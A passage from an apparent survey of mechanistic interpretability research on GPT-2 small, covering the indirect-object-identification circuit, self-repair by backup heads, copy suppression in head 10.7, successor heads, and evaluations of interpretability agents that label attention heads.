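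Direct logit attribution can do most of this first step without path patching or a corrupted prompt. It projects each head's output onto the direction that separates the logits of "Mary" and "John". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that repeats part of the IOI study with an open-source library, applies it to eight sentences. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are the largest positive contributors, and 10.7 and 11.10 are the largest negative ones. The same projection, applied to the whole residual stream after each layer, shows no preference for the right name until layer 7. Almost all of the preference comes from the attention heads in layer 9.

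### What steers the name movers

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They set these heads' values aside because the name movers copy what they read. They set the keys aside because "Mary" comes early in the sentence and attention only looks backward, so the vectors at "Mary" and the first "John" cannot contain information about which name will be repeated. That left the queries, which the name movers form at "to".

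Path patching into those queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, John. The heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" at the token "to".

Their output could steer the name movers through a token signal ("avoid the name John") or a position signal ("avoid the name in second place"). The two always agree in an ordinary IOI sentence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' output with their output on a different sentence, in which one or both signals had changed, and recomputed everything downstream. The table shows the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" after each replacement, with the names in the running example's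 original order.

| Names in the sentence that supplied the output | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
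| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The last column comes from a simple sum that they fitted to the results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is inverted. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The formula's predictions differ from the measured values by about 0.28 on average, so the effects of the two signals are nearly additive, and the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. In the fourth row, the token signal correctly marks John as the name to avoid but the position signal is inverted, and the model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". The two signals together also account for the whole average gap between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the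 first "John".

### Where the signals come from

The S-inhibition heads output the position of the first "John" but attend to the second. Some earlier head must therefore have written that position into the residual stream at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads read it through their values. Patching into those values revealed four heads with a clear effect.

Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Induction heads attend this way, so Wang and colleagues looked for the previous-token heads that feed 5.5 and 6.9 by patching into their keys at "went". They found 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the preceding token. They found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries, although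 Olsson and colleagues had described an induction mechanism in GPT-2 that works through queries.

To check that these labels hold outside IOI sentences, they ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most from a token to its earlier copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after the earlier copy, and both raised that token's logit. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 were the two heads that attended most to the previous token. These results are good evidence for the attention patterns, but they don't show what the heads contribute to the IOI task.

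Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three weaker heads. Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but spreads much of its attention over the words in between. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to "went", though 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention there and 5.9 also attends to words before the first "John". Wang and colleagues called all three "fuzzy" duplicate token and induction heads, and suggested that they amplify the position signal.

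The last experiment at this stage showed that the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. Replacing their output with their output on sentences where the position signal had changed produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the token signal directly from the second "John", since they attend to that word.

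### The backup name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do the same job, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting this to reveal any others, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the first round of path patching on the ablated model and found that heads that had barely mattered earlier had a strong direct effect on the logits. They took the eight that belonged to no other class and whose effect was above 2%, and called them backup name movers. Only four of them, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, resemble the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while 11.2 mostly attends to and promotes "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Some of the recovery also came from the negative name movers, which suppressed "Mary" less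 after the ablation. One of them, 10.7, even began to promote it.

The TransformerLens notebook shows the same thing with a single head. Head 9.9 adds 2.99 to a logit difference of 3.55, so deleting it should leave about 0.6, but the measured difference was 2.92. The largest changes were in head 10.7, which reduced the logit difference by about 1 less than before, and in head 10.10, which added about 0.8. The deletion also changes the scaling in the final layer normalisation, but only by about 4%, which is far too little to explain the result.

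This self-repair complicates circuit discovery because it makes a head look less important than it is. The backups are also hard to find, since they do little in the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They then ranked every head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. Measured against the 2022 list of backups, this ranking scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular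 heads and not to damage in general.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. The effect also isn't specific to GPT-2 small or IOI sentences. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text, though the compensation was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

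Whether the backups "take over" at all is now disputed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened a signal by degrees, where earlier studies had deleted it. Of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach, seven changed their contribution linearly as the signal weakened, and all seven pushed against it. The researchers conclude that such heads always oppose the signal and that ablation merely removes what they were opposing. This fits head 10.7 well. A complete knockout can't settle the question because it measures the response at only one signal strength, where a head that switches on can look the same as one that responds in proportion.

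### The finished circuit

The 26 heads implement a procedure that Wang and colleagues describe in three steps: find the names in the sentence, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. The table lists the seven classes of heads in the order information passes through them, except that the duplicate token and induction heads work in parallel.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | What it does |
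|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals where the name appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
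| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Mostly copies names once the name movers are gone |

The model marks the repetition at the second "John", moves that mark to "to", and uses it to direct the name movers' attention, rather than listing the names and crossing one out. The circuit therefore passes along the location of a name as well as the name itself, and Wang and colleagues compare this location to a pointer in a computer program. This mechanism also means the model has no separate test of who is giving and who is receiving, so an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" makes it choose "John" much more often.

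The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but each belongs to the circuit at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues describe the cutoff for including backup heads as arbitrary and report that the exact choice hardly changes the circuit's behaviour. Between versions of the paper, they added head 9.0 to the list and removed 11.3.

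Experiments that take much less work recover the circuit's outline. In the TransformerLens notebook, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the second mention of a name, which changes the right answer. Patching the residual stream one position at a time shows that the information that determines the answer is at the second name in the early layers and moves to "to" in layers 7 and 8. Patching whole heads then identifies 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 in the early layers, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle, and some of the name movers and negative name movers at the end.

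The notebook next patches only a head's values or only its attention pattern. The middle heads matter through their values, while the early and late heads matter through their attention patterns. This supports tracing the name movers through their queries and the S-inhibition heads through their values. But the quick version misses the backup heads and those with smaller effects, and it can't show which head feeds which.

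### What the trace left unexplained

The circuit contains no MLPs, but Wang and colleagues let every MLP run normally when testing it, so its score includes whatever the MLPs contribute. Ablating the MLPs one at a time had little effect, except for the first, which made the logit difference negative when ablated. Ablating all the others together also made it negative (−1.1), so the later MLPs matter as a group, though Wang and colleagues don't explain how.

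The first MLP may have little to do with IOI. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. The TransformerLens notebook offers the guess that, because these two jobs conflict, the first MLP may finish encoding each word, and later layers may read that version instead of the raw embedding. The evidence is only suggestive. MLPs may also matter more for IOI in other models. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda relays one of the researchers' observations that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, solves the task through a composition of MLPs.

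The second gap is that the trace doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", only what they read there. The researchers suspected that many components each contribute a little, and tracing one head at a time is poorly suited to finding such a mechanism. In *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, Conmy gives a toy case in which five heads each add 1 to the output. A search that keeps only effects of at least 2 misses all five, although together they produce the whole output.

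Third, nobody knew what the position signal contains, or how an induction head produces it. Induction heads normally raise the logit of the word that followed last time, here "went", which the IOI circuit doesn't need. The model also has duplicate token heads, which detect the repeated name directly. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". Their only evidence was that adding words at the start of the sentence, which moves every name but keeps the distance fixed, left the logit difference unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after).

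That expectation was wrong. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) broke the attention output of layer 5 into learned features and deleted them one at a time. Three features mattered, and all three respond to a repeated word according to whether its earlier mention came before or after "and". To test this without using the features, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second name with outputs from another sentence. That sentence had different names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". This kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%. Outputs from a sentence that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" kept just 43%.

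The 93% rules out distance as the main signal. The 43% shows that the word "and" itself matters, although part of the effect remains without it. The result also fits where the induction heads look. In "John and Mary … John", the word after the first "John" is "and", while in "Mary and John … John" it is the verb. An induction head could tell the two orders apart from that word, but Kissane and colleagues did not trace how the signal forms.

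Because of time, Wang and colleagues also did not check the weights of the duplicate token heads to see whether their QK matrices match a token to itself, or whether their OV matrices copy information about position. The evidence for those heads' function comes from attention patterns and patching, while the evidence that the name movers copy also includes a test of the OV matrix.

### What the researchers learned from doing it

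In an early version of the study, the researchers mistakenly took their ablation averages over IOI sentences, which left in the information that a name repeats. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads then appeared to have almost no effect, which made an essential part of the circuit look dispensable. They advise checking what information a replacement value still contains before interpreting any ablation.

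They also distinguish between finding the right heads and knowing what those heads pass to each other. They were most confident about the name movers, where the OV matrix, the attention pattern and the patching results all agree. Attention patterns gave them most of their early ideas, and patching between matched sentences linked a head's output to a particular fact about the prompt.

Averages can also mislead here, because the logit difference varies a lot from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean. The researchers had no good explanation for this. They think each template probably uses a slightly different circuit, and that the one they found is the most active across all templates. A sentence's meaning may also matter, since heads outside the circuit may respond to it. For example, if Elizabeth decides to give a bone to someone, "a dog" is a plausible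 continuation.

The researchers called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They reasoned that a task with discrete steps, like IOI, is more likely to be carried out by a circuit with discrete parts. They suspected that most language model behaviours consist of many small correlations spread across the network, which would make the IOI circuit unusually easy to find.

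## Working out what each attention head does

Tracing a circuit shows which heads matter for a task and which heads feed them. A name such as "name mover" goes beyond this by describing what the head does, and readers tend to assume the head does the same thing on other text. The evidence for a name can come from inspecting some attention patterns or from a calculation over the whole vocabulary. Some names from the IOI study have proved better supported than others.

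### Named heads before circuits

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues described what individual attention heads do in BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once. They found that some heads attend to delimiter tokens, some attend a fixed number of words away, and some spread their attention over the whole sentence. Others accurately pick out the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns or other mentions of the same entity. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) describes the usual method as plotting each head's attention weights as a grid and looking for patterns such as diagonal or vertical stripes.

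Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also tested which heads a translation model could do without. They gave each head a gate and penalized the model for every open gate, so that training would close as many as it could. The heads with specialized, often grammatical, roles were removed last. On English to Russian, they removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU on the standard 100-point scale for translation quality. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove many heads from trained models with little loss and reduce some layers to a single head.

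Many heads contribute little, but each still has an attention pattern that a researcher could describe. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant to it. In the toy model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. With softmax variants that let these heads reduce their attention, the model needed only about one head per hidden feature.

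Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes, as with the negative name movers, and the same pattern can fit several explanations. A head that attends to "Mary" on IOI sentences might be looking for names, for names that occur once, or for the word the model is about to predict. IOI sentences can't distinguish these explanations because "Mary" fits all three.

### Four tests for a role

The table lists the main tests, which work best in combination.

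| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on repeated random tokens | Where the head attends when grammar and meaning give no help | What it writes, and whether any task uses it |
| The OV matrix applied to every token in the vocabulary | What the head would write after attending to each token | Whether it ever attends there, and how it treats real inputs, which mix information |
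| Patching in the head's output from a prompt that differs in one fact | Which fact later components take from the head | What it does on other prompts |
| Ablation on ordinary text | When the head matters outside the task | Why it matters |

The first test is quick, and it can show whether a head behaves the same way in general or only on one template. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, rechecked the IOI labels by scoring heads for each behaviour. Head 0.5 scored highest as a duplicate token head, so they put it in that class in place of 0.10, one of the heads that Wang and colleagues had called "fuzzy". The score shows that 0.5 can detect duplicates, but only patching shows whether the task depends on it, so the score alone doesn't place 0.5 in the IOI circuit.

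They also found that 10.7, the negative name mover, has a high score as an induction head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, also used repeated random tokens but measured each head's effect on the output. They found that 10.7 pushed more strongly than any other head against the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Both results can hold if 10.7 attends where an induction head would but lowers the logit of the token it attends to instead of raising it.

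Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared heads by their weights alone. A head in GPT-2 small can write to only 64 of the 768 dimensions in the residual stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from only 64. Overlap between the dimensions one head writes to and those a later head reads from suggests that the later head uses the earlier one's output. This method recovered the link from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the name mover 9.6 without running the model on any IOI sentences. It also picked out 4.7, a head outside the IOI circuit whose weights overlap with those of many others. The overlap didn't show what 4.7 does, but when Yamagiwa and colleagues checked its attention, they found that it mostly attends to its own position. The method also missed some links that Wang and colleagues had found by patching.

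### Head 10.7: from negative name mover to copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what head 10.7 does on all the text GPT-2 small was trained on, not just on IOI sentences. They propose that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. They call this copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", copying it from the prompt. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war".

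This makes two predictions about the head's weights. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $t$. Let $m_s$ be the first MLP's output for token $s$, which stands in for the vector at a position that holds $s$. Then, ignoring layer normalisation,

$$a_{ts} = u_t^\top\, W_{OV}\, m_s \qquad\qquad b_{ts} = u_t^\top\, W_{QK}\, m_s$$

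Here $a_{ts}$ is the amount that the head adds to the logit of $t$ when it attends to $s$, and $b_{ts}$ is its score for attending to $s$ when the model is predicting $t$. If the head suppresses copies, attending to a token should lower that token's own logit most, so for each $s$, $a_{ss}$ should be among the most negative of the values $a_{ts}$. The head should also attend most to the token that the model is predicting, so for each $t$, $b_{tt}$ should be the largest of the values $b_{ts}$.

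McDougall and colleagues justify using the first MLP's output in place of the raw embedding. They deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, and the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't depend on the raw embedding, which supports the guess in the TransformerLens notebook that the first MLP finishes encoding each word.

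Both predictions held. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most after attending to it. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of" and "the". For 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token gave it the highest attention score in the vocabulary.

The second figure needs a control because GPT-2's embedding and unembedding share a matrix, so a head that matches identical words, as duplicate token heads do, might pass the test by accident. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with $m_t$ in place of $u_t$, so that the query described a word present at the position instead of one the model is predicting. The match became much weaker for head 10.7, which shows that this head responds to predictions. For head 3.0, a duplicate token head, the match was stronger with $m_t$ than with $u_t$.

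#### On ordinary text

The weights describe an idealized head that receives one clean token at a time. McDougall and colleagues next looked at OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and took the 5% of positions where 10.7 affected the output most. These account for half of the head's contribution to lowering the loss. They drew a sample and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

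1. A token already in the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head acted. (They read these predictions by multiplying the stream at that point by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens.)
2. The head gave that token its highest or second highest attention weight.
3. The token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

About 80% of the sample met all three.

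They then asked how much of the head's effect remains if it can do nothing except suppress copies. Of the vectors that the head sums, one for each earlier token, they kept only those whose source token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with their average. From each vector they kept, they removed everything except the part that lowers the logit of the source token itself. They compared the resulting predictions with the full model's by KL divergence, and did the same after removing the head's direct effect altogether:

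$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

On average, the version of the model in which the head could only suppress copies departed from the full model 76.9% less than the version with the head removed. In the 1% of cases where removing the head did the most damage, it departed 88.1% less.

This test is far stricter than those most named heads face, but the exact number depends on how the effect is measured. Copy suppression explains 82% of the effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change regardless of its sign. The procedure also keeps the head's real attention weights and only filters them. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, they recovered 25%. Counting close variants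 of a word, such as plurals and capitalized forms, and fitting two extra parameters for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

The procedure recovered 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. It often recovered more than half of the effect of other heads in the last three layers too, although none scored as high. A score of 50% or 60% is therefore weak evidence that a head suppresses copies. The weights, the control with $m_t$ and the examples from ordinary text are better evidence for the mechanism than the 76.9%.

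The mechanism is broader than strict copying because the head also suppresses close variants of the source word. When it attends to "prisons", it can suppress "prison" more than "prisons" itself. In 42% of the pairs that McDougall and colleagues examined, the source word was among the ten most suppressed tokens, but another token was suppressed most. In 90% of those cases, that token was related to the source word.

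#### What happened to the hedging guess

Copy suppression explains why 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer on IOI sentences. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the two negative heads receive from the name movers with its value on three-name prompts. The heads then attended to "Mary" only slightly more than to the first "John", with the average gap in attention falling to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. The negative heads suppress whatever the name movers have just predicted, so they suppress less when a researcher deletes the name movers, which is one source of self-repair.

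Wang and colleagues guessed that head 10.7 exists to hedge the model's predictions, and this is still one of several possible explanations. The head does make GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most heads make it more so. But McDougall and colleagues note that this could be a side effect, and that such heads may form because earlier layers learn to copy too readily. A third possibility is that they form because the shared embedding matrix makes the model inclined to repeat the current word. This can't be the whole reason, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia models, which don't share the matrix. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right, and a head's main job in the trained model need not be the reason it formed.

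*Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a 2025 reproduction study by Campregher, Chen and colleagues, tested the new label against a rival. Ortu and colleagues had proposed that heads 10.7 and 11.10 help the model state facts by suppressing false statements. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and GPT-2 small usually repeated the falsehood. When the reproduction study multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by 5, the number of true completions out of 10,000 rose from 412 to 5,032. Multiplying it by 10 gave 5,274.

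Both accounts predict this result, so Campregher and colleagues changed the prompts to state the truth the first time. A head that targets falsehoods should then have no effect on the answer, while a head that suppresses copying should make the model less likely to repeat it. The model did repeat it less often, giving the true answer less than 90% of the time with a factor of 5 and less than 70% with a factor of 10. The heads don't seem to supply the facts either. With a factor of 10, the model was right 71% of the time when the subject's name contained the answer, but only 23% of the time when it didn't. Copy suppression has now correctly predicted the result of a test that other people designed on a different task, though the size of each head's effect varied with the subject matter.

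### Successor heads

The name "copy suppression" describes a complete mechanism, including both what the head attends to and what it writes. Some names describe only the output. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified heads that take a token from an ordered sequence, such as numbers, months or days, and promote the next one, for example "Tuesday" after "Monday". They found such heads in models of different architectures and sizes.

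A name mover's OV matrix should turn each token into itself, whereas a successor head's should turn each token into the next item in its series. A successor head that can do this for several series presumably doesn't store a separate list for each. Gould and colleagues traced the behaviour to a shared set of "mod 10" features, which correspond to remainders after division by ten. These features appeared across architectures, which is better evidence of a real mechanism than finding them in one head in one model.

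They also examined training data and found that successor heads matter for predicting text that contains such sequences. The heads do other tasks too, so their name accurately describes only part of what they do.

### Several functions in one head

If one head can do several things, a single name may be the wrong kind of label. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tried to separate the functions inside a head with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simpler ones. For the QK matrix of a head in GPT-2 small, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes a sum of 64 terms:

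$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top p_k)(q_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term responds to one direction $p_k$ in the query position and one direction $q_k$ in the key position, and $\sigma_k$ sets its strength. Ahmad and colleagues also append a constant to each vector so that the head's bias terms fit the same formula. They decomposed the OV matrices and the MLPs in the same way, gave every direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible. On IOI sentences they kept about 9% of the directions. The reduced model's prediction matched the full model's on 77% of prompts, and its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model.

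In name mover head 9.6, one surviving direction gives a very high score to the first token of any text. Another separates names from actions. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school", it gives "Jerry" +2.87 and "went" −4.33. A third favours names, usually more strongly at their first mention than at their second. In head 9.9, one direction scores second mentions 2.31 lower on average than first mentions.

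Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a head holds several independent functions. In head 9.6, though, the two directions that distinguish names from verbs may just be parts of one function, since a head that copies names has to make that distinction somehow, and all the terms feed one softmax and produce one attention pattern. Finding these directions explains how 9.6 moves names but gives no reason to stop calling it a name mover. The first-token direction does look like a separate function, and Ahmad and colleagues found it in several heads and on other tasks. These heads may attend to the first token when their usual function doesn't apply, but nobody has tested that here. The evidence for some other directions is thin. One in 10.0 is supposed to favour the indirect object, but it does so in only 54 to 59% of cases.

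The decomposition also forces the directions to be at right angles to one another, though the model's own functions may not be. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes. Their causal test uses a different task, in which the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They set the gender-related directions to their average values for the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". Reversing nearly all predictions of both kinds required multiplying the strength by five. This shows that the directions can steer the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on them, since a signal that strong may never occur in normal use.

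One head can also have several names because different researchers study it on different tasks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gathers six published circuits, three of them in GPT-2 small. Head 9.9 is a name mover in the IOI circuit and a "letter mover" in a circuit for acronyms, where it copies a word's capital letter. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the IOI circuit, but in a circuit that compares years they carry the starting year to the end of the sentence. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous token heads in both the IOI and the acronym circuits. As with 10.7, a broader description may be better, such as "copies what it attends to" for 9.9, which would cover both of its names.

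### Labels written by AI agents

Testing each head this way takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to use AI models to do it. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and gave it the heads and MLPs of the six published circuits. The agent had to work out what each component does. It had 20 prompts from the task and tools for attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens, and it could also write its own prompts. In each round it studied the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. On average it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and a second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published ones.

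The agent's labels agreed with the human ones fairly well, though rarely perfectly. So did labels from a much simpler system, in which Claude wrote its description in one pass from a fixed set of results. Designing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure. Haklay and colleagues argue that this is partly a flaw in the measure, which scores only the final labels, not the work of testing them.

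The agent's tests of head 9.9 seem to have been limited. It varied the names, the verbs and the number of people, but all its reported prompts stayed close to the IOI format. It concluded that the head identifies human recipients in social situations and does not activate for companies or other non-human entities. But in the acronym circuit from the same collection, 9.9 copies letters from phrases like "Chief Executive Officer". A person or an automated agent who starts from one task's prompts can easily end up with a label that is too narrow.

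#### Memory or evidence

Claude had memorized the IOI circuit, which is a famous result. When Haklay and colleagues asked about it without supplying any experimental results, Claude listed all the name mover, S-inhibition and induction heads correctly and made mistakes only among the duplicate token heads. During the actual analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, although one of the single-pass descriptions used the term "name mover". GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. Claude did not recognise the study of a less famous circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, but still guessed a mechanism close to the published one.

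To find out whether the labels came from memory or from the experiments, they mixed noise into the results of every tool. At a noise level α, the system saw

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

If Claude were reciting the labels from memory, noise should hardly affect its performance. Performance on IOI stayed almost level up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply for both systems, so memory alone did not produce the labels.

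The plateau is harder to interpret, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge. It might reflect memory, or the real pattern might still be visible through the noise. The second explanation is plausible. If the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, then at α = 0.7 "Mary" would still have 0.27, and some random token would have 0.63. The pattern is not hard to spot if the random token changes from prompt to prompt while a name from the sentence always appears. A circuit that nobody has published would make a cleaner test.

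#### When the published label is the problem

When the agent and human researchers disagreed, the human label was sometimes wrong, or at least debatable. Earlier researchers had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head for its role in that model's IOI circuit. The agent didn't find this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

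That is still far more often than chance would produce in a text of any length, so the head has the tendency its name describes, although it doesn't act this way most of the time. The published label may be accurate for the IOI prompts but misleading as a general description. A paper can avoid this confusion by reporting the percentage and the text it was measured on.

In the box-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B, 40 heads are labeled "value fetchers", meaning they should attend to the correct object and promote it. On 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave their highest attention to the correct object less than half the time. The best head did so in 90% of examples and the worst in 2%. A name that describes the combined effect of a group this large may not describe many of its members.

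Because the published labels are unreliable, Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't assume they are correct. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the QK weights of each pair of heads, and separately the OV weights, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads were more interchangeable with their own group than with others. Across five circuits, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. Even in the IOI classes, which scored highest of the published groups at 0.21, the heads within a class are only loosely interchangeable. The test uses the task's own prompts, so it can't show whether the heads behave alike on other prompts.

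## Repeating the procedure on other tasks and larger models

We can't tell from IOI prompts alone whether the IOI circuit is typical of language models. To find out, researchers have repeated the procedure on other tasks, in larger models and at different points in training. Each of these extensions changed some of the choices in the method.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

IOI has one right answer and one wrong one, and the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced consists entirely of attention heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, chose a task with many right answers, in which MLPs turned out to do the main computation. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes a common year such as 1700 as one token and a rarer one such as 1732 as two ("17"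 and "32"). The model therefore never receives "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text, so they left out all single-token years.

The logit difference compares only two tokens, so Hanna and colleagues scored the model by probability instead. For a start year $s$ and a probability $p_y$ for each two-digit ending $y$, the score is

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

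This score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score well. The researchers therefore also measured $p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$, which is large only if the predictions jump at the start year, and got 6.0%. When the score is based on probabilities, patching may miss components that work against the right answer.

The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. If the original year ends in 32, a component that normally favours endings above 32 now favours endings above 01. These include the wrong answers from 02 to 32, so the score falls. A random start year would be less reliable, because a year later than the original would still push the model toward valid endings.

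#### The heads carry the year and the MLPs compare

Path patching to the logits identified the last four MLPs (layers 8 to 11) and head 9.1. An MLP at the end of the sentence can't read "32" directly from its earlier position, so Hanna and colleagues searched for heads that bring the year to it. MLP 9 depends on head 9.1, and MLP 8 depends on several heads in layers 5 to 8, including 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. These heads attend to "32" from the end of the sentence, and the logit lens shows that they raise the logit of the start year more than that of any other token. On their own, the heads promote a wrong answer, because the end year must be later than the start year.

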